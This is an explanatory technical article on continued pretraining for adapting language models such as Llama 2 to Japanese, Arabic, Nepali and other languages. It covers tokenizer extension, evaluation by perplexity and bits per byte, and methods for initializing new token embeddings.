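# Adapting Pretrained Language Models to New Languages through Continued Pretraining

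## What it means to adapt a language model to a new language

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text, one small piece at a time. Most openly released models were trained on far more text in English than in any other language, and they work worse in other languages. To get a good model for Japanese, Arabic or Slovene, developers often take one of these models and train it further on text in that language, which is called continued pretraining (many papers write "continual pretraining"). The language that dominated the original training, usually English, is the source language, and the new one is the target language. The model is called the base model before this further training and the adapted model after it.

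### Tokens, vectors and the training objective

Before a language model processes text, a separate program called the tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are units from a fixed list called the vocabulary. The vocabulary of Llama 2, a family of open models that Meta released in 2023, has 32,000 tokens. Developers build a vocabulary from a sample of text, typically by repeatedly merging the most frequent adjacent pair of units. Common English words become single tokens, while strings that were rare in the sample remain split into fragments.

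When the vocabulary lacks a character, the tokenizer falls back on the bytes in which a computer stores it. Fujii, Nakamura and colleagues (2024), in *Continual Pre-Training for Cross-Lingual LLM Adaptation*, give the example of 猫, the Japanese word for "cat", which Llama 2's tokenizer turns into three byte tokens that mean nothing on their own. The average number of tokens per word is the tokenizer's fertility for that language. High fertility makes text slower and more expensive to process, and less of it fits into what the model can take in at once (4,096 tokens for Llama 2). Tokenizers can differ widely in fertility for the same language. *Jais 3* (2026), the technical report on a family of Arabic models, reports 4.17 tokens per Arabic word for OpenAI's cl100k tokenizer and 1.86 for the Jais 3 tokenizer.

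Each token has an embedding vector, a list of numbers that the model learns in training and with which it reads the token. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 the list is 4,096 numbers long. The network passes the vectors of the text so far through its layers and arrives at a vector h that stands for the context. Each token v also has an output vector u(v), and the match between u(v) and h gives the token's probability of coming next:

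p(v | context) = exp(u(v) · h) / Σ exp(u(w) · h), with the sum over all tokens w in the vocabulary.

Adding a token to the vocabulary requires two new vectors, one to represent the token as input and one to score it as a possible output, and both start untrained.

Pretraining adjusts all of these numbers on raw text. The objective is to predict the next token, and the loss on a text of n tokens is

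L = −(1/n) Σ ln p(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁).

Training needs no labels because the text already contains the right answers. Perplexity is the exponential of L. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

### Why a model trained on English is weaker elsewhere

English makes up 89.70% of the training corpus described in Meta's paper *Llama 2* (2023). Another 8.38% has no identified language and is partly program code. German is next at 0.17%, and Japanese makes up 0.10%, or about one part for every 900 of English. Fujii and colleagues estimate that English pages on the web outnumber Japanese ones only about nine to one, so the ratio of English to Japanese is around a hundred times higher in the corpus than on the web it came from. *Llama 2* warns that the model may not be suitable for use in languages other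 than English.

The shortage of Japanese text hurts the model in several ways. The model gets little practice in Japanese grammar and words. Facts that people write down mainly in Japanese rarely appear in the corpus. And a tokenizer vocabulary built for English breaks Japanese text into fragments, so the model must make several predictions to produce one character. Newer models have narrowed the gap between English and other languages but have not closed it. On MMLU-ProX, a set of exam questions in many languages, *Jais 3* cites Arabic accuracy 14.7 percentage points below English for Llama-3.3-70B, 7.8 for Gemma-3-27B and 6.9 for Qwen3-32B.

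### What continued pretraining is, and what it is not

Continued pretraining trains a base model further with the same next-token objective but on different text. It differs from training from scratch only in its initial weights. A model trained from scratch starts with random weights and has to learn everything, including whatever is common to all languages, while continued pretraining starts from what the base model's weights already encode.

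Adapting an existing model can take much less training than starting from scratch. The Japanese model calm2-7b was trained from scratch on 1.3 trillion tokens of Japanese and English. Swallow, which Fujii and colleagues adapted from Llama 2, was trained on about 100 billion further tokens, and its 7B version averages 8.4 points more than calm2-7b on their Japanese tests. But Swallow also benefits from Llama 2's original training, which Meta had already done. The comparison is good evidence that reusing a model saves compute for whoever adapts it, but it doesn't show whether training on English first and Japanese second beats training on both together with the same total budget.

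Instruction tuning is a separate step that usually comes later. Developers train the model on requests paired with good answers so that it learns to respond to a user instead of just continuing a text. *Building a Strong Instruction Language Model for a Less-Resourced Language* (2026), on the Slovene model GaMS3, uses continued pretraining to adapt the model to the language and culture, followed by supervised fine-tuning. In practice, the two steps can overlap. The Jais 3 developers started from models that were already instruction-tuned and mixed about 3% Arabic instruction data into continued pretraining to maintain their chat behavior.

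### One adaptation step by step: Swallow

Swallow is a good example because Fujii and colleagues at the Tokyo Institute of Technology documented nearly every setting. They adapted the versions of Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

They began by extracting and cleaning about 173 million Japanese pages, some 312 billion characters, from 21 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

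The next step was vocabulary extension. They built a list of Japanese units from a sample of this corpus and added 11,176 of them to Llama 2's tokenizer, which brought the vocabulary to 43,176 tokens. Each new token's vector started as the average of the vectors of the old tokens that had spelled it, so the vector for 猫 would start as the mean of its three byte tokens' vectors. The new vectors add about 92 million parameters to the 7B model, a little over 1% of the total. The new tokens were meant to improve efficiency, and a control run without them scored about the same on most tasks.

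The training mix contained about 100 billion tokens, 90% Japanese and 10% English. Roughly 1.6 billion of the Japanese tokens came from Wikipedia and the rest from the web corpus. Half of the English was web text and half was scientific papers. The English was included for replay, which means mixing in text similar to the original pretraining data so that the model doesn't lose what it learned from that data. Severe loss of this kind is called catastrophic forgetting. Meta had not released Llama 2's training data, so the mix used other English text as a substitute.

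The evidence for the 9:1 ratio of Japanese to English is limited. For budget reasons, Fujii and colleagues compared it only with an even split, in short runs of about 20 billion tokens. They judged the two ratios by Japanese performance, and 9:1 scored slightly higher on average. They did not really test how well 10% English data protects the model's English.

Then they trained all the weights. Each update used 1,024 sequences of 4,096 tokens, or about 4 million tokens, the same batch size as in Llama 2's pretraining. At that size, 100 billion tokens take roughly 24,000 updates. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, rose over the first 1,000 updates to a peak of 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ for the 7B and 13B models and 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ for the 70B, then fell along a cosine curve to a thirtieth of the peak. The gradual rise keeps the first updates, when the new text is most unfamiliar,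 from moving the inherited weights too far, and the long decline lets the weights settle. The optimizer was AdamW, with β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.95, a weight decay of 0.1 and gradients clipped at 1.0. Training the 7B model took about 5 × 10²¹ arithmetic operations, or around 10,000 hours on one A100 graphics processor at the speed they report.

The average score on eight Japanese tests rose by about 7 points at every model size, while the average on six English tests fell by 2 to 5 points.

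### From encoders to strong multilingual models

The idea of adapting a language model to a new language is older than chat models. Around 2020, most work on language transfer used encoders, BERT-type networks that read a whole passage and learn by filling in masked words. Researchers would fine-tune a multilingual encoder on a task in English and then apply it to the same task in another language, often with no training examples in that language. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey, traces continued pretraining to studies from these years in which further training on text from a specialist field reliably improved results in that field. Work on encoders also led to language adapters, which are small trainable modules for a single language, and to the first methods for choosing the vectors of a new vocabulary.

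Meta's release of Llama in 2023 gave researchers a new starting point, a capable generative model with open weights that had been trained on almost no Chinese or Japanese. Cui, Yang and Yao extended its vocabulary for Chinese the same year, several Japanese groups did similar work on Llama 2, and Fujii and colleagues' Swallow followed that December. Other groups adapted Mistral 7B and Alibaba's Qwen models, which were already better at Japanese than Llama 2. In Fujii and colleagues' own comparison, these adaptations averaged higher than Swallow at similar sizes, with nekomata-14b scoring 51.5 and the 13B Swallow 46.3. Starting from a better base model raised scores about as much as a good part of the adaptation did.

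Base models then became more multilingual. Llama 2 had kept the first Llama's tokenizer. *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) inferred from the order of the merges in Llama 3's vocabulary that Meta had taken the 100,000 merges of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 tokenizer and added 27,744 more, learned mostly from non-English text and code. By 2025 and 2026, developers often started from a model that already handled the target language fairly well. For example, Arabic was the second-largest of 17 languages in the multilingual part of the pretraining data for K2 Horizon, the base of Jais 3. The Jais 3 developers therefore kept its tokenizer and continued pretraining on 201.5 billion tokens, a quarter of them replayed from the base model's own training. However, adapting a strong base doesn't always improve its performance in the target language. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (2026) re-tested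 Japanese adaptations and found that an adaptation of Llama 3.1 had improved on its base, while two adaptations of Qwen models could do worse in Japanese than their bases.

### How researchers measure the result

Perplexity on text held out from training takes the least compute to measure and is closest to what the training optimizes, but it doesn't show whether the model can answer a question. Researchers test that with benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with known answers. Since a base model has had no instruction tuning, they usually put a few solved examples in the prompt so the model can infer the task. The Swallow evaluation used four examples in most of the Japanese tests and eight in the English ones. This method is called in-context learning, and it doesn't change the model's weights.

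Some benchmarks are translations. MGSM, for example, consists of 250 arithmetic word problems translated by hand from the English set GSM8K. Each problem exists in both languages, so a gap between the two scores reflects a difference in language rather than difficulty. But a translated test keeps the concerns of the people who wrote the original, and it covers little Japanese history or law. Benchmarks written in the target language can cover such topics. NIILC, for instance, contains Japanese questions about facts found in an encyclopedia. These benchmarks, however, have no English counterpart for comparison. An adapted model can easily improve on one type and not the other, so a single average over both is hard to interpret.

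Both types contain mistakes. The Jais 3 developers had three language models judge the items in 15 Arabic benchmark sets and removed the 5.3% that all three flagged. One item gave 15 as the number of NATO members (there are 32), and in another the reference solution miscounted the coins in the question. Scores can also mislead when a model favors one answer. Fujii and colleagues dropped their tests of logical inference between sentences after finding that in three of the datasets the 7B Swallow gave the same answer more than 95% of the time. During training, its score on two datasets swung by about 40 points only because the answer it gave most often had changed.

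Perplexity can be misleading after vocabulary extension because it is an average per token, and the extension changes what a token is. Suppose the base model and the adapted model each need 200 bits in total to predict the same 300-byte Japanese passage (the sum of −log₂ p over all tokens). If the old tokenizer splits the passage into 100 tokens, the base model averages 2 bits per token and its perplexity is 2² = 4. Swallow's new vocabulary cut the token count of its Japanese corpus by 56%. At that rate, the passage has 44 tokens and the adapted model averages about 4.5 bits per token, so its perplexity is about 23, even though it predicts the passage as well as the base model does.

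The remedy is to divide by something that the tokenizer cannot change. *Bridging the Gap for Tokenizer-Free Language Models* (2019) starts from the observation that the information in a test set stays the same however one segments it. Dividing the total by the number of bytes gives bits per byte, which *Byte Language Models* (2026) computes from the ordinary loss as

bits per byte = (number of tokens / number of bytes) × L / ln 2.

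Both models in the example get 200/300, or 0.67.

This settles the problem of the token count, but bits per byte can still favor some tokenizers over others. In *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) computed it for untrained models that give every token the same probability. These models should score equally because they have learned nothing, but on English web text a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens scores best. Their other result is probably more important for comparing a base model with its adapted version, since both have been trained extensively. Across 85 tokenizers, with the same network layers and training documents, the correlation between bits per byte and scores on four benchmarks ranged from +0.02 to −0.30. If bits per byte reliably predicted benchmark scores, the correlation would be close to −1. A drop in bits per byte therefore shows that the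 model predicts the language better, but it is weak evidence that the model has improved in any other way.

Bits per byte, a model's total loss on a text divided by the text's length in bytes, is not a fair way to compare languages. A Khmer character typically takes three bytes and a Latin letter one, so equal skill produces a lower figure for Khmer. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) tested this on 50 small models, covering ten languages with five vocabulary sizes each, and found that bits per byte was lower for languages whose text took more bytes (a rank correlation of −0.94). To compare a model's performance in two languages, such as Japanese and English, the paper recommends using sentences paired with their translations and comparing the total loss on each side, without dividing by length.

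## Adding target-language tokens to the vocabulary

Most vocabularies are built with byte-pair encoding (BPE), which repeatedly merges a frequent pair of tokens into one new token. If the sample is mostly English, most merges build English strings. This is why Llama 2 needs three byte tokens for 猫 and has no token that joins two or more Japanese characters. Larger vocabularies have the same problem in a milder form. In *Beyond Initialization Loss*, Joshi, Vaidya and colleagues (2026) counted only 1,569 tokens containing Devanagari, the script of Hindi and Nepali, among the 131,072 in NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Nano. Its fertility on Hindi is 1.95 tokens per word, while English is typically close to 1.

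A word split into three tokens takes about three times the computation of a word with one token, in both training and generation. The computation for attention, the step that relates tokens to one another, grows with the square of the number of tokens. Where providers charge by the token, users of some non-Western scripts pay up to five times as much for comparable content, according to earlier work that Joshi and colleagues cite.

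A small vocabulary is only part of the reason some languages need so many tokens. Before BPE runs, many tokenizers cut text into word-like pieces with a fixed pattern, and BPE never merges across the cuts. Chaudhary (2026), in *Merge-Based Vocabulary Extension Stalls at the Pre-Tokenizer*, examined the pattern in Llama 3 and Qwen3, which treats a word as an unbroken run of Unicode letters. Devanagari, the script used for Nepali, writes most vowels as signs attached to a consonant, and Unicode classes these signs as marks, not letters. The pattern therefore cuts Nepali words at every vowel sign, and the two-word phrase for "government of Nepal" becomes six pieces. On translated sentence pairs, Llama 3 uses 2.58 times as many tokens for Nepali as for English, and Qwen3 uses 4.42 times as many. Qwen3.5, which has a larger vocabulary and a pattern that keeps the signs attached, uses 2.20 times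 as many.

### The steps of an extension

Vocabulary extension usually begins with training a new tokenizer on target-language text alone. For Swallow, Fujii and colleagues sampled 1.5 billion tokens from their web corpus, split the sample into words with a Japanese word segmenter and ran BPE on it to get a vocabulary of up to 16,000 units. They also tried 32,000 and 48,000 units, saw no difference on Japanese tasks and kept the smallest vocabulary.

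Next they discarded the tokens already in Llama 2's vocabulary. This left 11,176 new tokens, a number they adjusted to a multiple of 8 so that the enlarged matrices would divide evenly among processors. An extension for two languages also has to divide the new tokens between them. Teklehaymanot, Yadeta and Nejdl (2026), in *Expanding the Lexicon of Ge'ez Based African Languages*, extended XLM-R, a multilingual encoder, for Amharic and Tigrinya. They ranked the 20,000 most frequent new tokens in each language, then took tokens alternately from the two lists until they had 30,000 distinct ones. Fertility fell from 2.07 to 1.49 for Amharic and from 3.13 to 1.69 for Tigrinya.

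The tokenizer then needs merge rules for the new tokens. A BPE tokenizer applies an ordered list of merges and normally produces a token only if merges on that list build it. Herold, Kozielski and colleagues (2025), in *Vocabulary Customization for Efficient Domain-Specific LLM Deployment*, extended Llama 3.1 for online shopping text at eBay and put the new merges at the end of the list. The old merges then run as before, and the new ones can only combine the resulting tokens, so no text needs more tokens than it did with the original tokenizer. Putting new merges at the front reduced the token count of shopping text faster, but the tokenizer became less efficient on ordinary Wikipedia articles as more merges were added.

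Finally, both of the model's vocabulary matrices get a row for every new token. Swallow-7B's vectors have 4,096 numbers, so the added parameters come to

11,176 × 4,096 × 2 = 91,553,792,

or about 92 million. Some models use one matrix for both input and output, which halves the figure. In the simplest schemes the new rows start as averages of old ones, and continued pretraining does the rest.

The larger output matrix slightly increases the computation per token because the model must score every entry in the vocabulary. The effect is negligible in a model of 8 billion parameters, where Herold and colleagues added 30,000 tokens and measured a forward pass 1% slower. It can be large in a small model such as the smallest Gemma 3, where vocabulary vectors already account for 170 million of the 270 million parameters.

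The savings in Japanese are much larger than the overhead of the bigger vocabulary. Swallow's tokenizer needs 56.2% fewer tokens than Llama 2's for its Japanese corpus, so each token covers 1 / (1 − 0.562) ≈ 2.28 times as much text. A budget of 90 billion Japanese tokens, roughly what Swallow had, covers text that would have taken about 205 billion tokens with Llama 2's tokenizer. Similarly, the 4,096-token context window holds text that would have taken about 9,350 tokens. If every token took the same time to generate, Japanese text would be 128% faster to generate, but Fujii and colleagues report an improvement in generation efficiency of up to 78%.

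### Tokens that never appear

When a tokenizer is extended with tokens from one trained separately, its old merges can keep some of the new tokens from being used. Suppose the old merges turn "information" into "inform" and "ation", and the extension adds "infor" and "mation". The old merges run first, and nothing splits their results again, so neither new token can appear in this word, though each still takes up a row in both the input and output embedding matrices.

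Purason, Chizhov and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Old Tokenizers New Words*, test for unreachable tokens by running each token's own string through the tokenizer. If the result isn't that single token, no sequence of merges can produce it in any text. They extended four tokenizers for 70 languages in the usual way, and with 32,000 additions, between 8% and 11% of the new tokens were unreachable on average. Llama 3's tokenizer can still produce the ones that are whole words, because it skips the merges when a whole word is already in the vocabulary, but it can't produce the ones that are fragments of words.

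Their remedy is continued BPE training, which extends the existing tokenizer instead of training a second one. They split target-language text with the existing tokenizer, count adjacent pairs of tokens, merge the most frequent pair and repeat. Every new merge starts from tokens the old merges produce, so all the additions pass the test. For Qwen2.5 with 32,000 new tokens, the method compressed text 9.6% better on average than the usual method. In 10,000 documents per language, 7% of the tokens added by continued training never occurred, compared with 21% of those added by the usual method.

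The gain was largest for Latin and Cyrillic scripts, where old and new merges conflict over the same letters. For Japanese and Chinese it ranged from −1.0% to 1.4%. This fits the judgement of Fujii and colleagues that conflicts would be extremely rare in Swallow, because Llama 2 had no merged Japanese characters. Swallow probably lost very little by using the older method.

Continued BPE training can't merge tokens across the splits that the tokenizer makes before BPE begins, so each piece yields at least one token. For Nepali, Chaudhary calculates that no number of new merges can bring Llama 3 below 2.19 times the English token count, or Qwen3 below 2.17. The first 1,000 merges lowered Llama 3's ratio from 2.58 to 2.32, and the next 63,000 lowered it only to 2.20. Ten published extensions of Llama 3 and Qwen models, covering six scripts, all came within 4% of their own limits.

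His repair uses two text substitutions to add marks to the pattern's definition of a word, and then learns new merges. With 32,000 merges, Nepali needs 1.01 times as many tokens as English. Editing the pattern alone leaves Llama 3's ratio at 2.61, because the old merges still build the old fragments. The edit also leaves every English token unchanged. Developers who try this should check the tokenizer after loading it, because one class in version 5 of the Transformers library silently restores the original pattern.

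### Replacing the tokenizer instead

Vocabulary replacement discards the old tokenizer, including its merges and pre-tokenization pattern, and trains a new one for the languages the model will serve. The old merges no longer affect how text is split, and the embedding and output matrices need not grow. But the new tokenizer also splits English differently, so the model receives unfamiliar token sequences for text it used to handle well. Tokens in both vocabularies can keep their vectors, while the others need new ones, often without an exact breakdown into old tokens to initialize them from.

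Extension by continued BPE avoids both difficulties. Smith, Dakhran and colleagues (2026) used it in *In-Place Tokenizer Expansion for Pre-trained LLMs* to expand the vocabulary of an 8-billion-parameter Liquid AI model from about 65,000 tokens to 128,000. About 63,000 old tokens kept their vectors, and each of the roughly 62,000 new tokens splits exactly into old ones. Replacing the tokenizer doesn't provide this correspondence between old and new tokens, and it can require long training. Chaudhary cites earlier work in which a model adapted to program code recovered from the switch to a new tokenizer only after training on about 50 billion tokens. Researchers have still replaced tokenizers to adapt models to new languages, for example Mistral 7B's for German and Arabic.

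A middle course is to remove tokens that the planned languages rarely use and replace them with new ones. Purason and colleagues remove only tokens that no other token builds on, starting with the least frequent, so the remaining merges still work. They could delete up to 80,000 of the 128,000 tokens in Llama 3.1 8B without a noticeable loss on Estonian and English tasks. Performance in other languages would presumably suffer, so this approach mainly suits models with a narrow purpose. Purason and colleagues leave open whether extending the vocabulary or replacing tokens gives the better model.

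### Does extension improve quality?

The evidence that a model does better with real words than with bytes is weak, and it depends on what each comparison holds equal. With equal numbers of training tokens, the extended model is trained on more text for nearly the same compute. With equal text, it takes fewer updates and uses less compute, and its new vectors get less training. The best-known evidence against extension is from *LLaMA Beyond English* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which adapted the first LLaMA to Chinese. The table compares its result with the other comparisons in which an extended and an unextended generative model both received further training.

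| Study | Base model and language | What the runs had in common | Extended model compared with unextended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fujii and colleagues | Llama 2 7B, 13B and 70B, Japanese | Tokens, apparently, so also roughly compute | Question answering within about 10% either way; summarization 5–15% worse |
| Zhao and colleagues | LLaMA, Chinese | Text, apparently (1 million sentences) | Response quality 2.28 against 2.40, out of 3 |
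| Purason and colleagues | Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, Estonian | Text (24 billion characters, half of them English) | 1B about equal; 3B slightly worse on two tests |
| Chaudhary | Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 0.6B, Nepali | Text (1 GB each of Nepali and English) | Bits per byte worse by 0.012 and 0.060 |

Fujii and colleagues attribute the extra text in Swallow's training to the vocabulary extension, which implies that both runs had the same token budget. If so, Swallow was trained on about 2.3 times as much Japanese as its unextended counterpart, with no consistent gain. The additional text may have been worth little, but Swallow's average score was still rising at 100 billion tokens, so it is at least as plausible that the text helped and the new, less-trained tokens cancelled the benefit. The drop in summarization appeared at all three sizes and remained after instruction tuning. The 7B and 70B Swallow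 models summarized slightly worse than Llama 2 (18.3 against 19.1 and 22.7 against 23.6). Fujii and colleagues suspect that extension does more harm in tasks with long inputs, though summarization was the only task to show a consistent loss.

Zhao and colleagues used far less training, continuing pretraining on about 0.5 billion tokens of Chinese with and without extension. They then trained both models on 950,000 instruction examples and had GPT-4 grade the answers. The extended model scored 2.279, below both the unextended model (2.399) and LLaMA with the same instruction data but no Chinese pretraining (2.379). Half a billion tokens is very little for training thousands of new vectors, so the result mainly shows that extension is a bad choice at that scale.

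They conclude more broadly that extending the vocabulary is unfavourable even with tens of billions of training tokens. They base this on a comparison with Chinese LLaMA, the extended model of Cui, Yang and Yao, which was trained on about 30 billion tokens of Chinese. The unextended model scored higher after 1,000 instruction examples (1.562 against 1.244) and after 5,000, but Chinese LLaMA was marginally ahead after 950,000, at 2.406. The comparison can't isolate the effect of the larger vocabulary, because Chinese LLaMA also learned from different text and through LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices in place of the full weights.

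The Estonian experiment gives a fairer picture of the trade-off. Purason and colleagues replaced 16,000 tokens in Llama 3.2's vocabulary with Estonian ones, which cut the training data from 7.2 to 5.3 billion tokens and training time by 26%. The 1B model performed about as well as it did with its original tokenizer. The 3B model fell from 0.835 to 0.822 on an automatic measure of English-to-Estonian translation, and from 52.9% to 48.7% on Estonian reading comprehension, where the margins of error are about 3 points each way. A developer with a fixed budget could have used the saved time to train on more Estonian text, which might have closed the gap, but the experiment didn't test this.

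Chaudhary comes closest to separating the effect of text from that of compute. He predicted in advance that his repaired tokenizer would match both the original one and standard extension, but this prediction failed. When trained on equal amounts of text, both models predicted unseen Nepali best with the original tokenizer. Llama reached 0.471 bits per byte with the original tokenizer, 0.483 with standard extension and 0.509 with the repaired tokenizer. For Qwen, the figures were 0.501, 0.561 and 0.570.

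Some of the original tokenizer's lead over standard extension probably comes from additional training. On Qwen, it split the same text into 46% more tokens than standard extension did, and its lead was 0.060. On Llama, it produced only 8% more tokens, and its lead was 0.012. Two models are too few to establish a pattern, but these results are consistent with the number of updates mattering. So is the effect of a higher learning rate. When Chaudhary tripled it on Qwen, the lead shrank to 0.030, perhaps because the new vectors had needed larger steps to catch up.

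The repaired tokenizer packs more text into each token, so when both extended versions were trained on the same text, the repaired one received 26% fewer updates than standard extension. He retrained it for the same number of updates, repeating about 35% of the data. On Qwen, the repaired version went from trailing standard extension to beating it, at 0.549 bits per byte against 0.559 (lower is better). On Llama, it still trailed, but by half as much. The original tokenizer still did best in every case, but he didn't rerun it with fewer updates, so it's unclear how much of its lead would remain with equal compute. The budget was also small, and every model he tested scored near chance on reading comprehension, which leaves bits per byte as the main evidence.

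Much longer training seems to repair the initial damage. When Smith and colleagues changed the vocabulary of Liquid AI's model, its average benchmark score dropped by 5.8 points. Training only the new vectors on 600 billion tokens recovered 4.8 of those points, and training all the weights on another 400 billion brought the model to the original's level or above it. But this comparison is with the model before extension, and an unextended copy trained on the same trillion tokens might have improved further. Herold and colleagues found the eBay model's quality unchanged after extension and 10,000 further updates, but they also compared it with the model they had started from.

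Results for encoders are also mixed. Teklehaymanot and colleagues extended XLM-R's vocabulary and tested how accurately it labeled names in Tigrinya. On words that the original tokenizer split into more pieces, extension without further pretraining lowered accuracy from 94.6% to 87.6%, and continued pretraining raised it to 95.7%. But even after continued pretraining, the extended model was much worse than the original at finding answers in a passage, with its Amharic score falling from 58.5 to 48.9. They did not give the same pretraining to a model with the original vocabulary, so the small gain in labeling names may have come from the additional text alone.

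None of these comparisons shows that a larger vocabulary makes a generative model better in the target language. The case for extension therefore rests on efficiency, where the evidence is stronger, at least for models that use their new tokens. A model could keep generating words from the old fragments, and then generation would be no faster. Herold and colleagues checked this and found that their model preferred the new tokens for about 98% of words in texts of 15 words or more. With 20% fewer input and output tokens, their server handled 21% more requests of 300 words and 29% more of 3,000 words. Smith and colleagues estimate, from token counts and measured time per token, that their model generates Hindi, Vietnamese and Thai 2.2 to 3.7 times faster per character.

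Before any training, a developer can calculate how many tokens the new vocabulary would save by running both tokenizers on a text sample. For Llama 2 and Japanese, it saves more than half the tokens in every later use of the model, which may justify a small loss in summarization performance. For Llama 3 and Nepali, standard extension can save at most 15%, which is hard to justify because the model may also predict Nepali slightly less well.

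## Choosing starting vectors for the new tokens

A new token needs starting values for both its embedding and its output vector, and bad values cause different problems in each. The network looks up the embedding only when the token occurs, so a meaningless embedding affects only the predictions that follow. The network uses the output vector in every prediction, so a new token that gets a high score by accident lowers the probability of every other token, including the English ones.

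Gosal, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Bilingual Adaptation of Monolingual Foundation Models*, replaced 5% of Llama 2's vocabulary with Arabic tokens. When the new tokens started with random vectors, the loss on the first training step was 16.31. This is worse than giving all 32,000 tokens equal probability, which would produce a loss of ln 32,000 ≈ 10.4. Starting from the average of the existing vectors lowered the loss to 9.15.

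### Averages of existing vectors

The simplest safe start is the average of all n existing vectors:

e(new) = (1/n) Σ e(i), and u(new) = (1/n) Σ u(i).

Starting new tokens at the average output vector is safe because the exponential of an average is never larger than the average of the exponentials. If Z = Σ exp(u(i) · h) is the sum over the n old tokens, each new token adds at most Z/n, and m new tokens raise the sum to at most Z(1 + m/n). Gosal and colleagues' main tokenizer adds 32,000 Arabic tokens to Llama 2's 32,000, so the sum at most doubles. Each old token therefore keeps at least half its probability, and the loss on English text that contains no new tokens rises by at most ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

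The drawback, as Teklehaymanot and colleagues point out, is that all new tokens start from the same vector and only training separates them. The default in the Transformers library, which John Hewitt proposed in 2021, adds a little random noise to the average, but the starting vectors are still almost identical.

Swallow's method, the subword mean, gives each token its own start. For a new token t that the old tokenizer splits into N pieces s₁ … s_N, the formula is

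e(t) = (1/N) Σ e(sᵢ).

Suppose the old tokenizer splits the Slovene word "mačka" (cat) into "ma", "č" and "ka", with the made-up embeddings (1, 2, 2), (2, 1, −2) and (0, 0, 3). Their average is (1, 1, 1), which becomes the starting vector for "mačka". Weighting the pieces by their number of characters (2, 1 and 2 out of 5) gives (0.8, 1.0, 1.6) instead.

Averaging also shortens vectors. Each piece in the example has length 3, but their mean has length √3 ≈ 1.73, because the pieces point in different directions. One correction, norm calibration, scales the new vector to a typical length for existing tokens. With a target length of 3, "mačka" would start at about (1.73, 1.73, 1.73).

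The plain average has another weakness for output vectors. The new token's starting score is the average of its pieces' scores, but where "mačka" should begin, the old model had to predict only "ma". The scores of "č" and "ka" at that point are weak evidence of whether the word is likely. Linder (2025) therefore copies the first piece's output vector in *Vocabulary expansion through optimal initialization*, a thesis on adding tokens for program code.

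### Borrowing from tokens with similar meanings

If the old pieces are bytes, as with 猫, their average carries little information about cats. Several methods instead combine the vectors of existing tokens c that mean something similar:

e(t) = Σ w(c) e(c), where the weights w(c) are non-negative and add up to 1.

The weights come from word vectors trained separately from the language model. *WECHSEL* (2021) uses static word vectors that cover several languages in one space, so 猫 lies close to "cat" and its starting vector can draw on the model's vector for "cat". The paper transferred English RoBERTa and GPT-2 models to French, German, Chinese and Swahili. The transferred models outperformed earlier single-language models that had trained for much longer.

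FOCUS, which Dobler and de Melo published in 2023, needs no bilingual dictionary. It relies on tokens that the old and new vocabularies share. The procedure splits target-language text with the new tokenizer and trains auxiliary vectors f on it, then compares each new token with the shared ones:

z(c) = cos(f(t), f(c)) / τ, and w = sparsemax(z).

Here cos is the cosine similarity and τ is a small constant that magnifies the differences between similarities. Sparsemax picks the weights closest to z that are nonnegative and sum to one, which sets the weights of weak matches to exactly zero. The starting vector for a new token therefore combines the vectors of only a few old tokens.

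Gosal and colleagues tried a different source of knowledge, the Arabic model Jais-30B. They took the 21,377 tokens that Jais and Llama 2 had in common and fitted a linear map by least squares:

minimize ‖W e_Jais + b − e_Llama‖² over W and b.

Applying the map to Jais's vectors for the new Arabic tokens gave them starting points in Llama 2's space.

OFA, a 2024 method by Liu, Lin, Wang and Schütze, applies similarity weighting to a compressed embedding matrix. It factorizes the matrix as E ≈ F P, where each row of F holds r coordinates for one token and all tokens share P. Each new token therefore needs only r new numbers, for example 400 instead of thousands, and OFA sets them to a weighted combination of old tokens' coordinates. This reduction matters most when a model gains tokens for many languages at once.

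### Predicting vectors with a network

A hypernetwork is a network whose output is the weights of another network. *Zero-Shot Tokenizer Transfer* (2024) trains one to predict token vectors for any tokenizer, including one unrelated to the original. Each training step samples a random tokenizer T, splits text x with it, and has the hypernetwork H produce the vectors. Training then adjusts H to lower the language model's loss L:

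minimize the average of L(x; T, H(T)) over tokenizers T and texts x.

After that, handling a new tokenizer takes only a pass through H. Most of the computation goes into training H, which developers must repeat for each language model. *Universal Cross-Tokenizer Distillation via Approximate Likelihood Matching* (2025) trained the hypernetwork to reproduce the original model's behavior rather than to predict the next token. This raised accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, from 67.5% to 74.0% after a switch to the Mistral v2 tokenizer with no further training.

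*Defragmenting Language Models* (2026) derives a new token's starting vectors from the base model's own layers. As the model reads the pieces of a word, its early layers combine them into a representation of the whole word. The method finds the earliest layer where this has succeeded and takes that layer's output at the last piece. Two mappings, fitted on tokens the model already has, convert this output into the new token's embedding and output vector.

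### Whether a lower starting loss gives a better model

Joshi and colleagues ran the most systematic comparison, testing more than 20 ways to set the starting vectors for 25,600 new Hindi tokens in Nemotron-3-Nano. They measured the loss before any training and again after 50 steps, or about 0.42 billion tokens, of an even mix of Hindi and the original English, code and mathematics data. All weights were trainable and the peak learning rate was 10⁻⁵. The table shows a selection of the methods. Each uses the same rule for both vectors unless otherwise noted.

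| Starting vectors | Loss before training | Loss after 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all tokens | 13.35 | 5.53 |
| Mean of existing Hindi tokens | 10.88 | 4.74 |
| FOCUS, borrowing only from Hindi tokens | 7.55 | 3.28 |
| Five most similar tokens, by Gemma 2 embeddings | 8.10 | 3.22 |
| Subword mean | 7.50 | 2.81 |
| Subwords weighted by length | 7.22 | 2.82 |
| Subword mean, embeddings stretched to Hindi length | 7.37 | 2.75 |
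| Subword mean, embeddings and output vectors stretched | 17.62 | 2.91 |
| Longest subword as embedding (stretched), subword mean for output | 7.25 | 3.03 |
| Subword mean as embedding (stretched), length-weighted for output | 7.26 | 2.72 |

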